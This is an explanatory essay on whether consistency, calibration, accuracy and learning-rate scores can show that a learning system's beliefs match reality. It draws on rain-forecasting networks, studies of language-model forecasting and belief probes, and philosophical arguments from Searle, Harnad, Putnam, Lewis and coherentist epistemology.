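# What consistency and calibration can show about whether a learning system's beliefs match reality

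## The question and the four measures

A learning system is a computer program that sets its internal parameters from data, rather than only following rules that somebody wrote out. Examples include neural networks that forecast the weather and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment (a "token") after another. People who rely on such systems want to know whether what the systems have learned matches reality. The obvious check is to compare it with the world directly, but a system can also compute scores on itself that measure whether its answers agree with each other, whether its predictions come true, whether its confidence matches its success rate, and how fast its errors shrink. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much such scores can show.

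*Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) describes a small network, with 50,202 adjustable parameters, that forecasts rain across the contiguous United States. For each point on a grid, it takes in six hourly forecasts and returns one probability distribution for the total rainfall over those six hours. Hamill trained it on the first nine days of each month of 2025 and tested it on the days from the 12th onward, against rainfall totals from a radar-based record. When the network gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained about 90 percent of the time. For a simpler method that treats each hour's rain as independent of the next hour's, the figure was only about 77 percent.

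Suppose the network logged its forecasts alongside the rainfall totals that followed. What could it infer about itself from that log, and how much of that could it still infer without the rainfall totals?

### Two senses of matching reality

Whether a learning system's beliefs match reality depends on two questions. The first is what an internal state is about. This is its content, and it determines what would make the state true or false. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein explain this using truth conditions. They say a state represents the world if it depicts the world truly when things are one way and falsely when they are another. The second question is whether a state that has content is true. For example, a forecast of heavy rain over Atlanta on a day that stays dry has content and is false, while an unlabelled number in a spreadsheet can't be false because it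 isn't about anything.

The distinction matters even for the rain network. Its 0.9 at some grid point could be about rain on the ground or about what the radar record will show, or it could be a bare number that meteorologists choose to read as being about rain. The first two are nearly the same over most of the country, but they can differ in the mountains. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (Hamill, 2026) describes an earlier version of the network that supplies the hourly forecasts. It notes that where terrain blocks the radar beam, the rainfall record relies on the background forecast of another weather model. A forecast there can therefore match the record but be wrong about the rain on the ground.

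A single day's outcome cannot make a forecast of "70 percent" true or false. For degrees of belief, the counterpart of truth is accuracy, which means assigning high probability to what happens and low probability to what does not.

### The four measures

Consistency is the absence of contradiction among a system's answers. Two of its simplest requirements are

$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A)=P(A')\ \text{ whenever } A' \text{ is a rewording of } A.$$

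*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten conditions of this kind. In one example, a forecaster gives 0.5 to Trump being elected US president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. These should sum to 1 but sum to 1.2, a miss of 0.2. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured the same miss on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities depended on how the researchers extracted them. It missed by 0.122 when it wrote them out, and by 0.293 when the researchers took them from its first output token.

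Negation and rewording are special cases of probabilistic coherence, the requirement that all the stated probabilities together obey the probability axioms. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by treating the stated probabilities as prices. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's scaled return would land between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would land between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would land between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities sum to only 0.7833, so anyone who buys a one-unit bet on each of the smaller ranges and sells a one-unit bet on the full range gains about 0.033, whatever the stock does.

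*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a different quantity with a similar name, "outcome consistency", which measures whether an AI agent always succeeds or always fails when it repeats the same task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, but someone still has to mark each run as a success or failure, so the score can't be calculated from the agent's outputs alone.

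Prediction accuracy compares each stated probability $p_i$ with what happened, $y_i$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Its two standard scores are

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. For example, a forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.8 on five days, four of which are rainy, and 0.2 on another five, one of which is rainy. Eight days then contribute 0.04 each and two contribute 0.64 each, which average to a Brier score of 0.16. The log loss is 0.50. A forecaster that gives 0.5 every day would score 0.25 and 0.69. Both scores are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. They differ on extreme errors. If a forecaster gives a probability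 of zero to something that then happens, the Brier score for that event is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Hamill trained the earlier version of the hourly rain network on the negative log-likelihood, which extends log loss from yes-or-no events to rainfall amounts.

Calibration error asks whether events given 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. The usual version sorts forecasts into $B$ bins by stated probability, compares the average forecast $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the frequency of the event $\bar y_b$, and weights each gap by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in the bin:

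$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar p_b\rvert .$$

The ten-day forecaster has a calibration error of zero, since it rained on 80 percent of the days given a 0.8 chance and 20 percent of the days given a 0.2 chance. If the forecaster had given 0.9 and 0.1 instead, each bin would be off by 0.1, so the calibration error would be 0.1, and the Brier score would rise to 0.17.

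Calibration is one component of the Brier score. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the meteorologist Allan Murphy's standard decomposition, in which the score equals a squared measure of miscalibration, minus resolution, plus the unavoidable uncertainty of the event. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. For the overconfident ten-day forecaster, the terms are 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, which is one reason to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

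Learning rate, in the sense that matters for this question, is how fast prediction error falls as data arrive. (Engineers use the same phrase for a step-size setting they choose before training.) If $L(n)$ is the loss after $n$ examples, the learning rate between two points is the downward slope of the loss curve:

$$\text{learning rate}=\frac{L(n_1)-L(n_2)}{n_2-n_1}.$$

A rain model whose log loss falls from 0.60 after 1,000 days of data to 0.50 after 2,000 has a learning rate of 0.10 per thousand days. The slope flattens as a model improves, because some uncertainty about rain will always remain, so anyone comparing two systems has to state where on the curve they are comparing them. The loss also has to be measured on data the system has not trained on, because training loss can keep falling while a system overfits, which means it fits quirks of its training samples that do not carry over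 to new ones. When building the six-hourly network, Hamill found that drawing many samples from the same storm let the network overfit within its first pass through the data.

| Measure | Computed from | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answers to negated, reworded or otherwise related questions | No |
| Prediction accuracy | Stated probabilities and what happened | Yes |
| Calibration error | Stated probabilities, in bins, and how often the event happened in each | Yes |
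| Learning rate | Prediction loss at several points in training | Yes |

### What "from its own outputs" covers

Consistency is the only one of the four measures that can be calculated without the rainfall totals. Andrews and Sarkar asked a language model about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and were able to score the coherence of its answers immediately. But they acknowledge that coherent answers can still be wrong. For example, a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

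Consistency with hourly rain forecasts does not settle the forecast for a longer period. Suppose each of six hours has a 30 percent chance of rain. The chance of rain at some point could be anything from 30 percent, if the hours are always all wet or all dry, to 100 percent, if the wet hours are spread out as widely as possible. If the hours were independent, it would be 88 percent. Every value in that range is consistent with the hourly forecasts, and only rainfall records can narrow it down. The simpler method in Hamill's comparison assumes independence. It builds its totals directly from the hourly distributions, so they are always consistent with those distributions, but its 90 percent forecasts came true only 77 percent of the time.

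Some consistency follows from a system's design alone. Hamill's network returns a single distribution, so the probability it gives to more than 10 mm can never exceed the probability it gives to more than 1 mm, even before training.

Checking consistency also takes some outside help, because somebody has to know which question negates which. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to generate the related questions and a separate call to discard pairs that were not related in the intended way. A system that checks itself has to rely on its own interpretation of "not" and "or", and an error there would distort both its answers and the check.

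Accuracy, calibration error and learning rate all depend on outcomes, which come from outside the system. A system that examines its own calibration and finds it good may be right to conclude that its beliefs match reality, but it has not used internal means in any sense that would make this surprising, because the rainfall totals came from a network of radars. "From its own outputs" can therefore mean outputs alone, in which case only consistency qualifies, or outputs plus whatever data the system receives. The second reading already includes some contact with an outside source, and the dispute is over what that contact amounts to.

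Checking forecasts against outcomes may show less than it seems to, because a system learns the outcomes from a record, and records have faults. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ERA5 contains too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, and models trained on it inherit both faults. When Schmitt and colleagues retrained one such model on satellite measurements of rain, its overprediction of light rain fell by a third. A model that trains on ERA5 and scores itself against ERA5 could appear well calibrated despite the drizzle problem, because its forecasts and the recorded outcomes share it. Schmitt and colleagues note that the satellite record has biases too.

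The gap between the record and the world is wider for language models. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, the outcome is the next token of some existing text. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that this rewards a model for predicting text and puts no direct pressure on it to represent the world or truth. If a mistake is common in writing, a model with low log loss will give it a high probability.

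### What it would take for a language model to have beliefs

People can use the rain network without settling whether it has beliefs. The question is harder to avoid for language models, because a model will produce many different sentences on one subject and it is unclear which of them, if any, count as what it believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes examining the model's internal activity. A researcher trains a probe, a small separate program that takes this activity as input and outputs a label such as "true" or "false", and then asks whether the representation the probe has found behaves like a belief. The paper sets four criteria for this, each a matter of degree.

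Accuracy requires that the decoded verdicts be mostly right on questions the model would be expected to know. Coherence requires that they obey logic or the probability axioms, stay consistent when sentences are reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a researcher can test coherence there without knowing the answer. Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires that the model draw on the representation to produce its output. A researcher might test this by pushing the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and checking whether the model starts recommending a newspaper for the rain.

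Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Their example is a set of earlier probes that had scored above 80 percent on simple factual statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent, which showed that the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

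Two of the four criteria, accuracy and coherence, are also among the measures under discussion. Anyone who accepts the accuracy criterion has already decided that a system whose states are wrong about nearly everything does not have beliefs, so the claim that a system's beliefs are largely true is partly settled by definition, at least on the easy questions. Herrmann and Levinstein recognize that a model fed nothing but lies might draw reasonable conclusions that are all false. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but rejected the idea mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test. That is a sensible reason for a research programme to choose accuracy, but a weaker basis for a claim about what belief is.

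A purely behavioural test does not use the accuracy criterion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief. In the most capable models, that number predicted the remaining answers well, ranking pairs of them correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models fitted this pattern less well. The test does not check answers against outcomes, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about every patient.

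Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion about coherence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, probed 12 models and found nearly coherent probabilities, with median distances from exact coherence between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. But they trained the probes on labelled statements, which gave the probes information about what is true, so the results are less independent of outcomes than they look.

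### Four positions

Four positions compete over what these measures can show.

- The philosopher John Searle's argument, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, leads to the view that running a program never suffices for meaning, so that no internal score can give a system's states content.
- Coherence theorists of justification hold that when many beliefs support one another, which takes more than an absence of contradiction, their mutual support is a sign that they are true.
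- A group of mathematical theorems supports the claim that a system that predicts or acts well enough across enough tasks must contain a world model, an internal structure from which one could predict how its environment behaves.
- Externalists place both meaning and reliability in the links between a system and its surroundings, and treat every internal score as at best a symptom of those links.

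## The view that no internal score can supply meaning

On the most sceptical of the four positions, a system could score perfectly on all four measures and still have no beliefs about anything. Every measure uses answers, probabilities and outcomes that somebody has already interpreted. John Searle gave the best-known argument that a program cannot supply that meaning for itself.

### The Chinese room

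Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that detail isn't in the story.

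Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English equally well, but he understands those.

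In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols according to their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such rules, including rules that produce perfect answers in Chinese.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. If running a program were enough for understanding, whoever ran this one would understand Chinese.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

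Searle draws the same conclusion about intentionality, the philosophical term for a state's being about something and so having content. He writes that formal symbol manipulations have "only a syntax but no semantics". He accepts that some machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He holds that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical workings, and that an artificial system would need equal causal powers to produce it too.

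The person in the room could also compute the four measures. Suppose the questions are about tomorrow's weather and each answer includes a probability. The rulebook lists which strings of symbols negate each other, so the person adds the two probabilities and records how far the sum is from 1. The next day, a slip of paper arrives with one of the strings marked 1 or 0. If the person gave that string 0.7 and it is marked 1, they square the difference and write down 0.09. Averaging these squared differences gives the Brier score. Grouping the strings by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share marked 1 gives the calibration error. The rulebook could also include a procedure for adjusting its tables after each slip to reduce the average error, and the person would then be training a learning system by hand. They might learn that strings given 70 percent receive a 1 about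 70 percent of the time without knowing that the strings are about the weather.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

When Searle presented the argument at Berkeley, researchers told him that the person is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This objection, called the systems reply, accepts that the person doesn't understand Chinese but rejects step 4.

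Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the calculations mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese. A defender might say that the memorised program forms a subsystem that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands English. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it also processes information.

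This answer is weaker than it looks, because a person may lack an ability that something inside them has. People can't digest most plant fibre, for instance, but their gut bacteria can. Defenders of the systems reply also deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only shapes, so Searle can't take that for granted. He is more convincing when he points out that the only reason to believe in an understanding subsystem is that the answers match a native speaker's, and the two sides disagree about whether such a match is enough. Neither side has established its view of step 4.

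Researchers at Yale offered the robot reply. They suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see and act on the things it talks about. Searle notes that by adding causal relations with the outside world, they concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he sends out move the arms, but he knows none of this and still only follows rules.

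The robot reply matters for the three measures that need outcomes. In the weather room, the slips marked 1 and 0 might come from a rain gauge on the roof or from coin tosses. To the person inside, they are only more symbols, and the rules for scoring them are the same either way.

But Searle is again looking for the understanding in the person. Externalists don't require anyone inside to know about the links that give a state its content. People can see without knowing that they have retinas. If externalists are right, the slips could be about rain because of their link to the gauge, even though the person has never heard of the gauge. That would be a serious problem for Searle's conclusion about robots, but the meaning would come from the gauge, not from the scores. The person would compute the Brier score in the same way if the slips came from coin tosses.

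The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as an attempt to refute functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not the material that plays that role. A functionalist who accepts every step of the argument has to give up the idea that software alone could have a mind.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) generalizes Searle's example. He asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who interpret them. The words in a book have meaning only because readers give it to them, and he thinks the same is true of a computer's symbols if the computer handles them purely by shape.

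Harnad illustrates this with a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from it would look up one meaningless string and find only more meaningless strings. Harnad calls this task difficult but not impossible, because people who decipher ancient languages do something similar by relying on their first language and experience of the world. He thinks learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone is impossible, and he considers this closer to the position of a computer that has only symbols.

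A learner could compare every entry in such a dictionary with every other, find them all consistent, and still not know which word means "horse". The learner might also become good at guessing the next word of a definition from the words before it. This would be real predictive success, but only at predicting more of the dictionary.

Harnad thinks the problem has a solution. In his proposal, a system first forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, which let it judge how alike two inputs are. It then learns which features reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. The word "horse" becomes the name of that learned category. Once a few words are connected to the senses in this way, the system can learn others from descriptions, just as someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what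 a zebra is from a sentence. Harnad warns that connecting even those first words takes more than plugging in a camera, because he thinks picking out the things that symbols refer to makes up most of cognition.

Searle's criticism therefore applies to neural networks as well as to programs with explicit rules, while Harnad's applies only to the programs, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out. Harnad even proposes neural networks as a way to learn the sensory categories. Language models are hard to place in his account. They are neural networks, so they aren't symbol systems by his definition, but a model trained only on text is in much the same position as the dictionary learner because it receives only words.

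The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for "natural language understanding". They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, including what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn it. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in place of the other.

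The octopus manages small talk. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks what the other person thinks, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise that followed similar messages, and the islander takes this as a real opinion. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are and nothing in the earlier messages resembles the request.

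The bear example turns a claim about meaning into a prediction about behaviour, which later models have contradicted. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its continuations were useless, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. If the chatbots succeed because they have read a great deal about bears and the octopus had not, then the octopus failed because it had heard too little, not because text lacks meaning. If Bender and Koller hold instead that even a perfect answer would lack meaning, the bear example is irrelevant to their argument. Searle avoids this difficulty by assuming from the start that the answers are perfect.

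### Does thought need senses?

The grounding argument still has defenders. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) combines Searle's room with Harnad's dictionary. It describes a person who looks up each Chinese character and returns the matching output, and argues that computers have the same problem when they process human language. It extends the point from logical formulas to ordinary words, arguing that "like symbols, text is ungrounded". On this view, text remains ungrounded no matter how well the outputs seem to an outsider to match the inputs.

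Goldstein and Levinstein reject this conclusion for language models. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Most of these theories involve the state's links to the world or its role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue directly that the grounding challenge fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein focus on theories that explain representation through physical processes, and mostly set aside those that treat it as basic or dependent on conscious experience. They acknowledge that it is hard to say whether AI systems could have the properties those other theories require. Searle also thinks that intentionality has physical causes, but he would deny that a program is enough to supply the right ones, so evidence about a model's internal organisation would not change his mind. The disagreement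 is mainly about which theory of content is right, and better measurements of language models won't resolve it.

Another reply is that thought may not need senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any ability to sense. It might think about mathematics, for example, or its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think or understand.

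This works well against the claim that thought requires senses, but it helps less with thoughts about rain. A being that had never had contact with weather could presumably think about prime numbers, but it is much less clear how its thoughts could be about rainfall in Atlanta and not about some other process with the same pattern. A language model isn't completely cut off from weather, because people who had seen rain wrote much of the text it trained on. Whether that indirect link is enough is a question for theories of content.

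### Putnam's permutation argument

Searle and Harnad rely on intuitions about what someone in an odd situation would understand. The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a related result using logic. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the simplest version, which uses a permutation, or reshuffling, of the objects in the world, so that the word "cat" might apply to cherries. If every other word changes to match, the pattern of true and false sentences stays the same, so we can't use it to detect the difference.

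For example, take three objects, the cities Atlanta, Boston and Denver, and a language with three names and one predicate. In the ordinary interpretation, $a$ names Atlanta, $b$ names Boston, $c$ names Denver, and $W$ applies to the cities where it is raining. Suppose it is raining in Atlanta and Boston but not in Denver.

Now define a permutation $\pi$ that moves each city along by one:

$$\pi(\text{Atlanta})=\text{Boston},\quad \pi(\text{Boston})=\text{Denver},\quad \pi(\text{Denver})=\text{Atlanta}.$$

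Write $I$ for the ordinary interpretation. A new interpretation $J$ applies $\pi$ to everything:

$$J(n)=\pi(I(n))\ \text{ for each name } n,\qquad J(W)=\{\pi(x): x\in I(W)\}.$$

Under $J$, the name $a$ refers to Boston, $b$ to Denver and $c$ to Atlanta, while $W$ applies to Boston and Denver. Every name now refers to a different city, but no sentence changes its truth value.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation | Truth value in both |
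|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ is $W$ | Atlanta is in {Atlanta, Boston} | Boston is in {Boston, Denver} | True |
| $b$ is $W$ | Boston is in {Atlanta, Boston} | Denver is in {Boston, Denver} | True |
| $c$ is $W$ | Denver is in {Atlanta, Boston} | Atlanta is in {Boston, Denver} | False |

The table comes out this way because $\pi$ matches objects one to one, so an object belongs to a set exactly when its image belongs to the image of the set. Longer sentences also keep their truth values, because the truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, and "some" and "every" still range over the same three cities. The same reasoning works for any number of objects and predicates.

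To extend the example to other days, let $W$ under the new interpretation apply to Boston whenever it rains in Atlanta, to Denver whenever it rains in Boston, and to Atlanta whenever it rains in Denver. "$a$ is $W$" is then true on the same days under both interpretations, so a forecaster who gives that sentence a probability of 0.7 sees the same sequence of ones and zeros. Consistency depends only on the probabilities, and the other three measures also depend on the ones and zeros. All four are therefore the same under both interpretations, so no score of this kind can show whether $a$ refers to Atlanta or Boston.

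Under both interpretations, "$a$ is $W$" is true exactly when it rains in Atlanta. The permutation changes what the parts of the sentence refer to but not the conditions under which the whole sentence is true. This limits the result, because someone who cares only about those conditions could accept the argument without changing their approach.

*Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) gives a different argument that threatens truth as well. In the three-city example, suppose it is raining only in Denver, and a system holds that $a$ and $b$ are $W$ and $c$ is not. Under the ordinary interpretation, the system is wrong about all three cities. But if $W$ applies to Atlanta and Boston whatever the weather, the system is right about all three. Interpretations like this are easy to find because any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language is true under some interpretation, provided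 there are enough objects. If an interpretation only has to make the system's beliefs true, a consistent system can hardly be wrong.

The problem remains even when observations are added. Putnam imagines an ideal scientific theory that is consistent and agrees with everything humans could observe. He even assumes that the words for observable qualities apply correctly to all observable things. Many interpretations still fit the theory, and they assign different referents to words for unobservable things, such as "electron". If the theory only has to predict sensory experiences correctly, even "cat" and "dog" can refer to different things in different interpretations. Perfect accuracy on every observable outcome would therefore leave open what many words refer to.

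Putnam extends the argument to the idea that the brain works like a computer with an internal language. He asks how the language's terms could come to apply to external things if the brain's understanding of the language is entirely a program for using it. The program, like any other, refers only to what is inside the computer.

Putnam's argument supports the sceptical position, but his own solution to the problem it raises does not. He blames the assumption that one can first describe how people use a language and then ask separately which objects it is about, rather than concluding that people fail to refer to cats. He suggests that understanding a language consists in mastering ways of verifying its sentences. If he is right, a system that checks its statements against experience already has part of what understanding requires, and the measures come much closer to meaning than Searle would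 allow.

### Causes and natural kinds

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, agrees that Putnam's argument proves something but thinks Putnam has misidentified what. The argument starts from the idea that words refer to whatever makes our theory true. This works well for a few words at a time. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to things. But if every word gets its reference this way, no words already have a reference to rely on, and almost any theory will come out true in almost any world. Lewis notes that the mathematician Max Newman had made essentially the same point in 1928. Lewis concludes that something else must constrain reference.

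Putnam argues that appealing to causation does not settle what words refer to. Someone might say that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replies that this is "just adding more theory". The new sentences about causation can be reinterpreted like any others, so "causes" could refer to some other relation that makes them all true.

Lewis answers that Putnam has confused two requirements. A causal theorist requires an interpretation to fit the actual causal relations, rather than to make the *sentences about causation* true. This seems right. Rain raises the level in a gauge even if nobody has a theory of gauges and the gauge lacks the word "causes". Lewis concedes that nobody can win the argument on Putnam's terms, since Putnam can question the reference of the words in any answer. But Lewis says that "truth is one thing, winning disputations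 is another", and a correct account of reference may be impossible to defend against someone who challenges each word.

Lewis prefers a different constraint, which he takes from the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most sets of things in the world are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis thinks these more natural sets are better candidates for what words refer to. Naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. "Grue" things, roughly those that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, form a less natural class still. In the three-city example, "cities where it is raining" is more natural than a class that includes Boston whenever Atlanta is wet, so Lewis can reject the permuted interpretation.

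One problem is that this requires the world to be already divided into natural and arbitrary classes, a position van Fraassen (1997) calls "anti-nominalism" in *Putnam's Paradox*. Another is that it can't settle cases where two interpretations are equally natural. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board. Suppose we reflect the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8, so that F5 becomes E6 and D6 becomes F4. The starting position and the rules stay the same, every legal game becomes another legal game, and the reflected squares are just as natural as the originals.

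The researchers also trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. But they trained the probes by comparing that activity with the actual board. If they had labelled the squares according to the reflected board, the same probes would have had different names and the same error rate. The model's success at the game can't settle which square "F5" refers to, because that depends on how people record Othello games.

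Naturalness gives performance a larger role than Searle would accept. For Lewis, the correct interpretation balances making the overall theory true against assigning natural referents, so the content of a system's statements depends partly on how well they would fit the world under each interpretation. But a score would also have to take into account which classes are natural, which is a fact about the world that the system's outputs alone don't provide.

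### How far the arguments reach

These arguments concern what gives a state its content. They do not show that scores are useless as evidence of truth once the content is fixed. Searle holds that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. On his view, the weather room's forecasts are still about the weather to the Chinese speakers who read them. If it rains on 90 percent of the days when the room gives a 90 percent chance of rain, those readers have good reason to bring umbrellas on such days, even if nothing in the room understands the forecasts.

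Searle also accepts that behaviour can be evidence of a mind. He agrees that it would be rational to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person across a wide range of situations, if we knew nothing else about it. He would withdraw the attribution on learning that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. When critics point out that behaviour is also the only way to tell that other people understand, he replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how we know who has it. Someone who rejects step 4 of his argument could therefore treat high scores as evidence of understanding without claiming that understanding consists of them.

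Putnam's argument applies to people as much as to machines. A meteorologist's sentences keep their truth values under a permutation just as a network's do. If this made the network's calibration worthless as evidence, it would make the meteorologist's worthless too, along with every experiment recorded in sentences. So the argument can't support the claim that machines in particular lack contact with reality. That claim requires either Searle's view that brains have special causal powers or some difference in how people and machines connect to the world.

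Scores can even provide some evidence about content when only a few interpretations are plausible. Suppose Hamill's rain network made forecasts for mountain areas, where the radar record can differ from the rain on the ground, and the forecasts were well calibrated against the record but not against rain gauges. That would be a reason to think an output of 0.9 is about the record and not the rain. But somebody would have to install the gauges and propose the two interpretations before scores could provide evidence for either.

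## The view that coherence is a sign of truth

If a system's states have content, we can ask whether they are true. Coherentists about justification think that the way beliefs fit together can help answer this question, though few now claim that coherence makes beliefs true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherentists typically hold that truth is correspondence with the world, or take the notion of truth for granted. Many treat coherence as an indication of truth.

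Coherentism is a response to a problem about reasons. Someone who expects rain tomorrow might give falling air pressure as the reason, but that is another belief, which needs its own reason, and so on. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as a person's beliefs about what they see. Coherentists hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs that fit together, rather than passing along a chain from one belief to the next. A single belief is justified by contributing to that system.

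Coherence requires more than consistency. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), borrow an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. One set of beliefs contains "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black". Another contains "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday". Both sets are consistent, but only the beliefs about ravens support one another. In BonJour's 1985 account, a system is also more coherent when its beliefs are connected by more and stronger inferences, and less coherent when it splits into unrelated parts or leaves anomalies unexplained. Olsson points out in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2018) that BonJour gives no rule for combining these criteria when they conflict.

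### Isolation, rival systems and input

According to the isolation objection, if coherence is only a relation among a system's own beliefs, it is hard to see why it should indicate anything about the outside world. A good novel, for example, is coherent even though its events are invented. A related objection is that every coherent system has equally coherent rivals that are incompatible with it. One forecaster might believe that it rained in Atlanta overnight, that the streets are wet and that the water level in the rain gauge has risen. Another might believe that the night was dry, that the streets are dry and that the level hasn't changed. The beliefs in each set support one another, and nobody could choose between the sets without looking outside.

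BonJour answered by requiring input from observation. Some beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous", meaning that they arise without inference, as when someone glances out of a window and finds themselves believing that it is raining. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), describes BonJour's Observation Requirement, under which a system must include laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of such beliefs. The forecaster who invented a dry night would then have to explain away many spontaneous beliefs about puddles. BonJour argued that if a system meets this requirement and stays coherent and stable over a long period, its beliefs are likely to be true.

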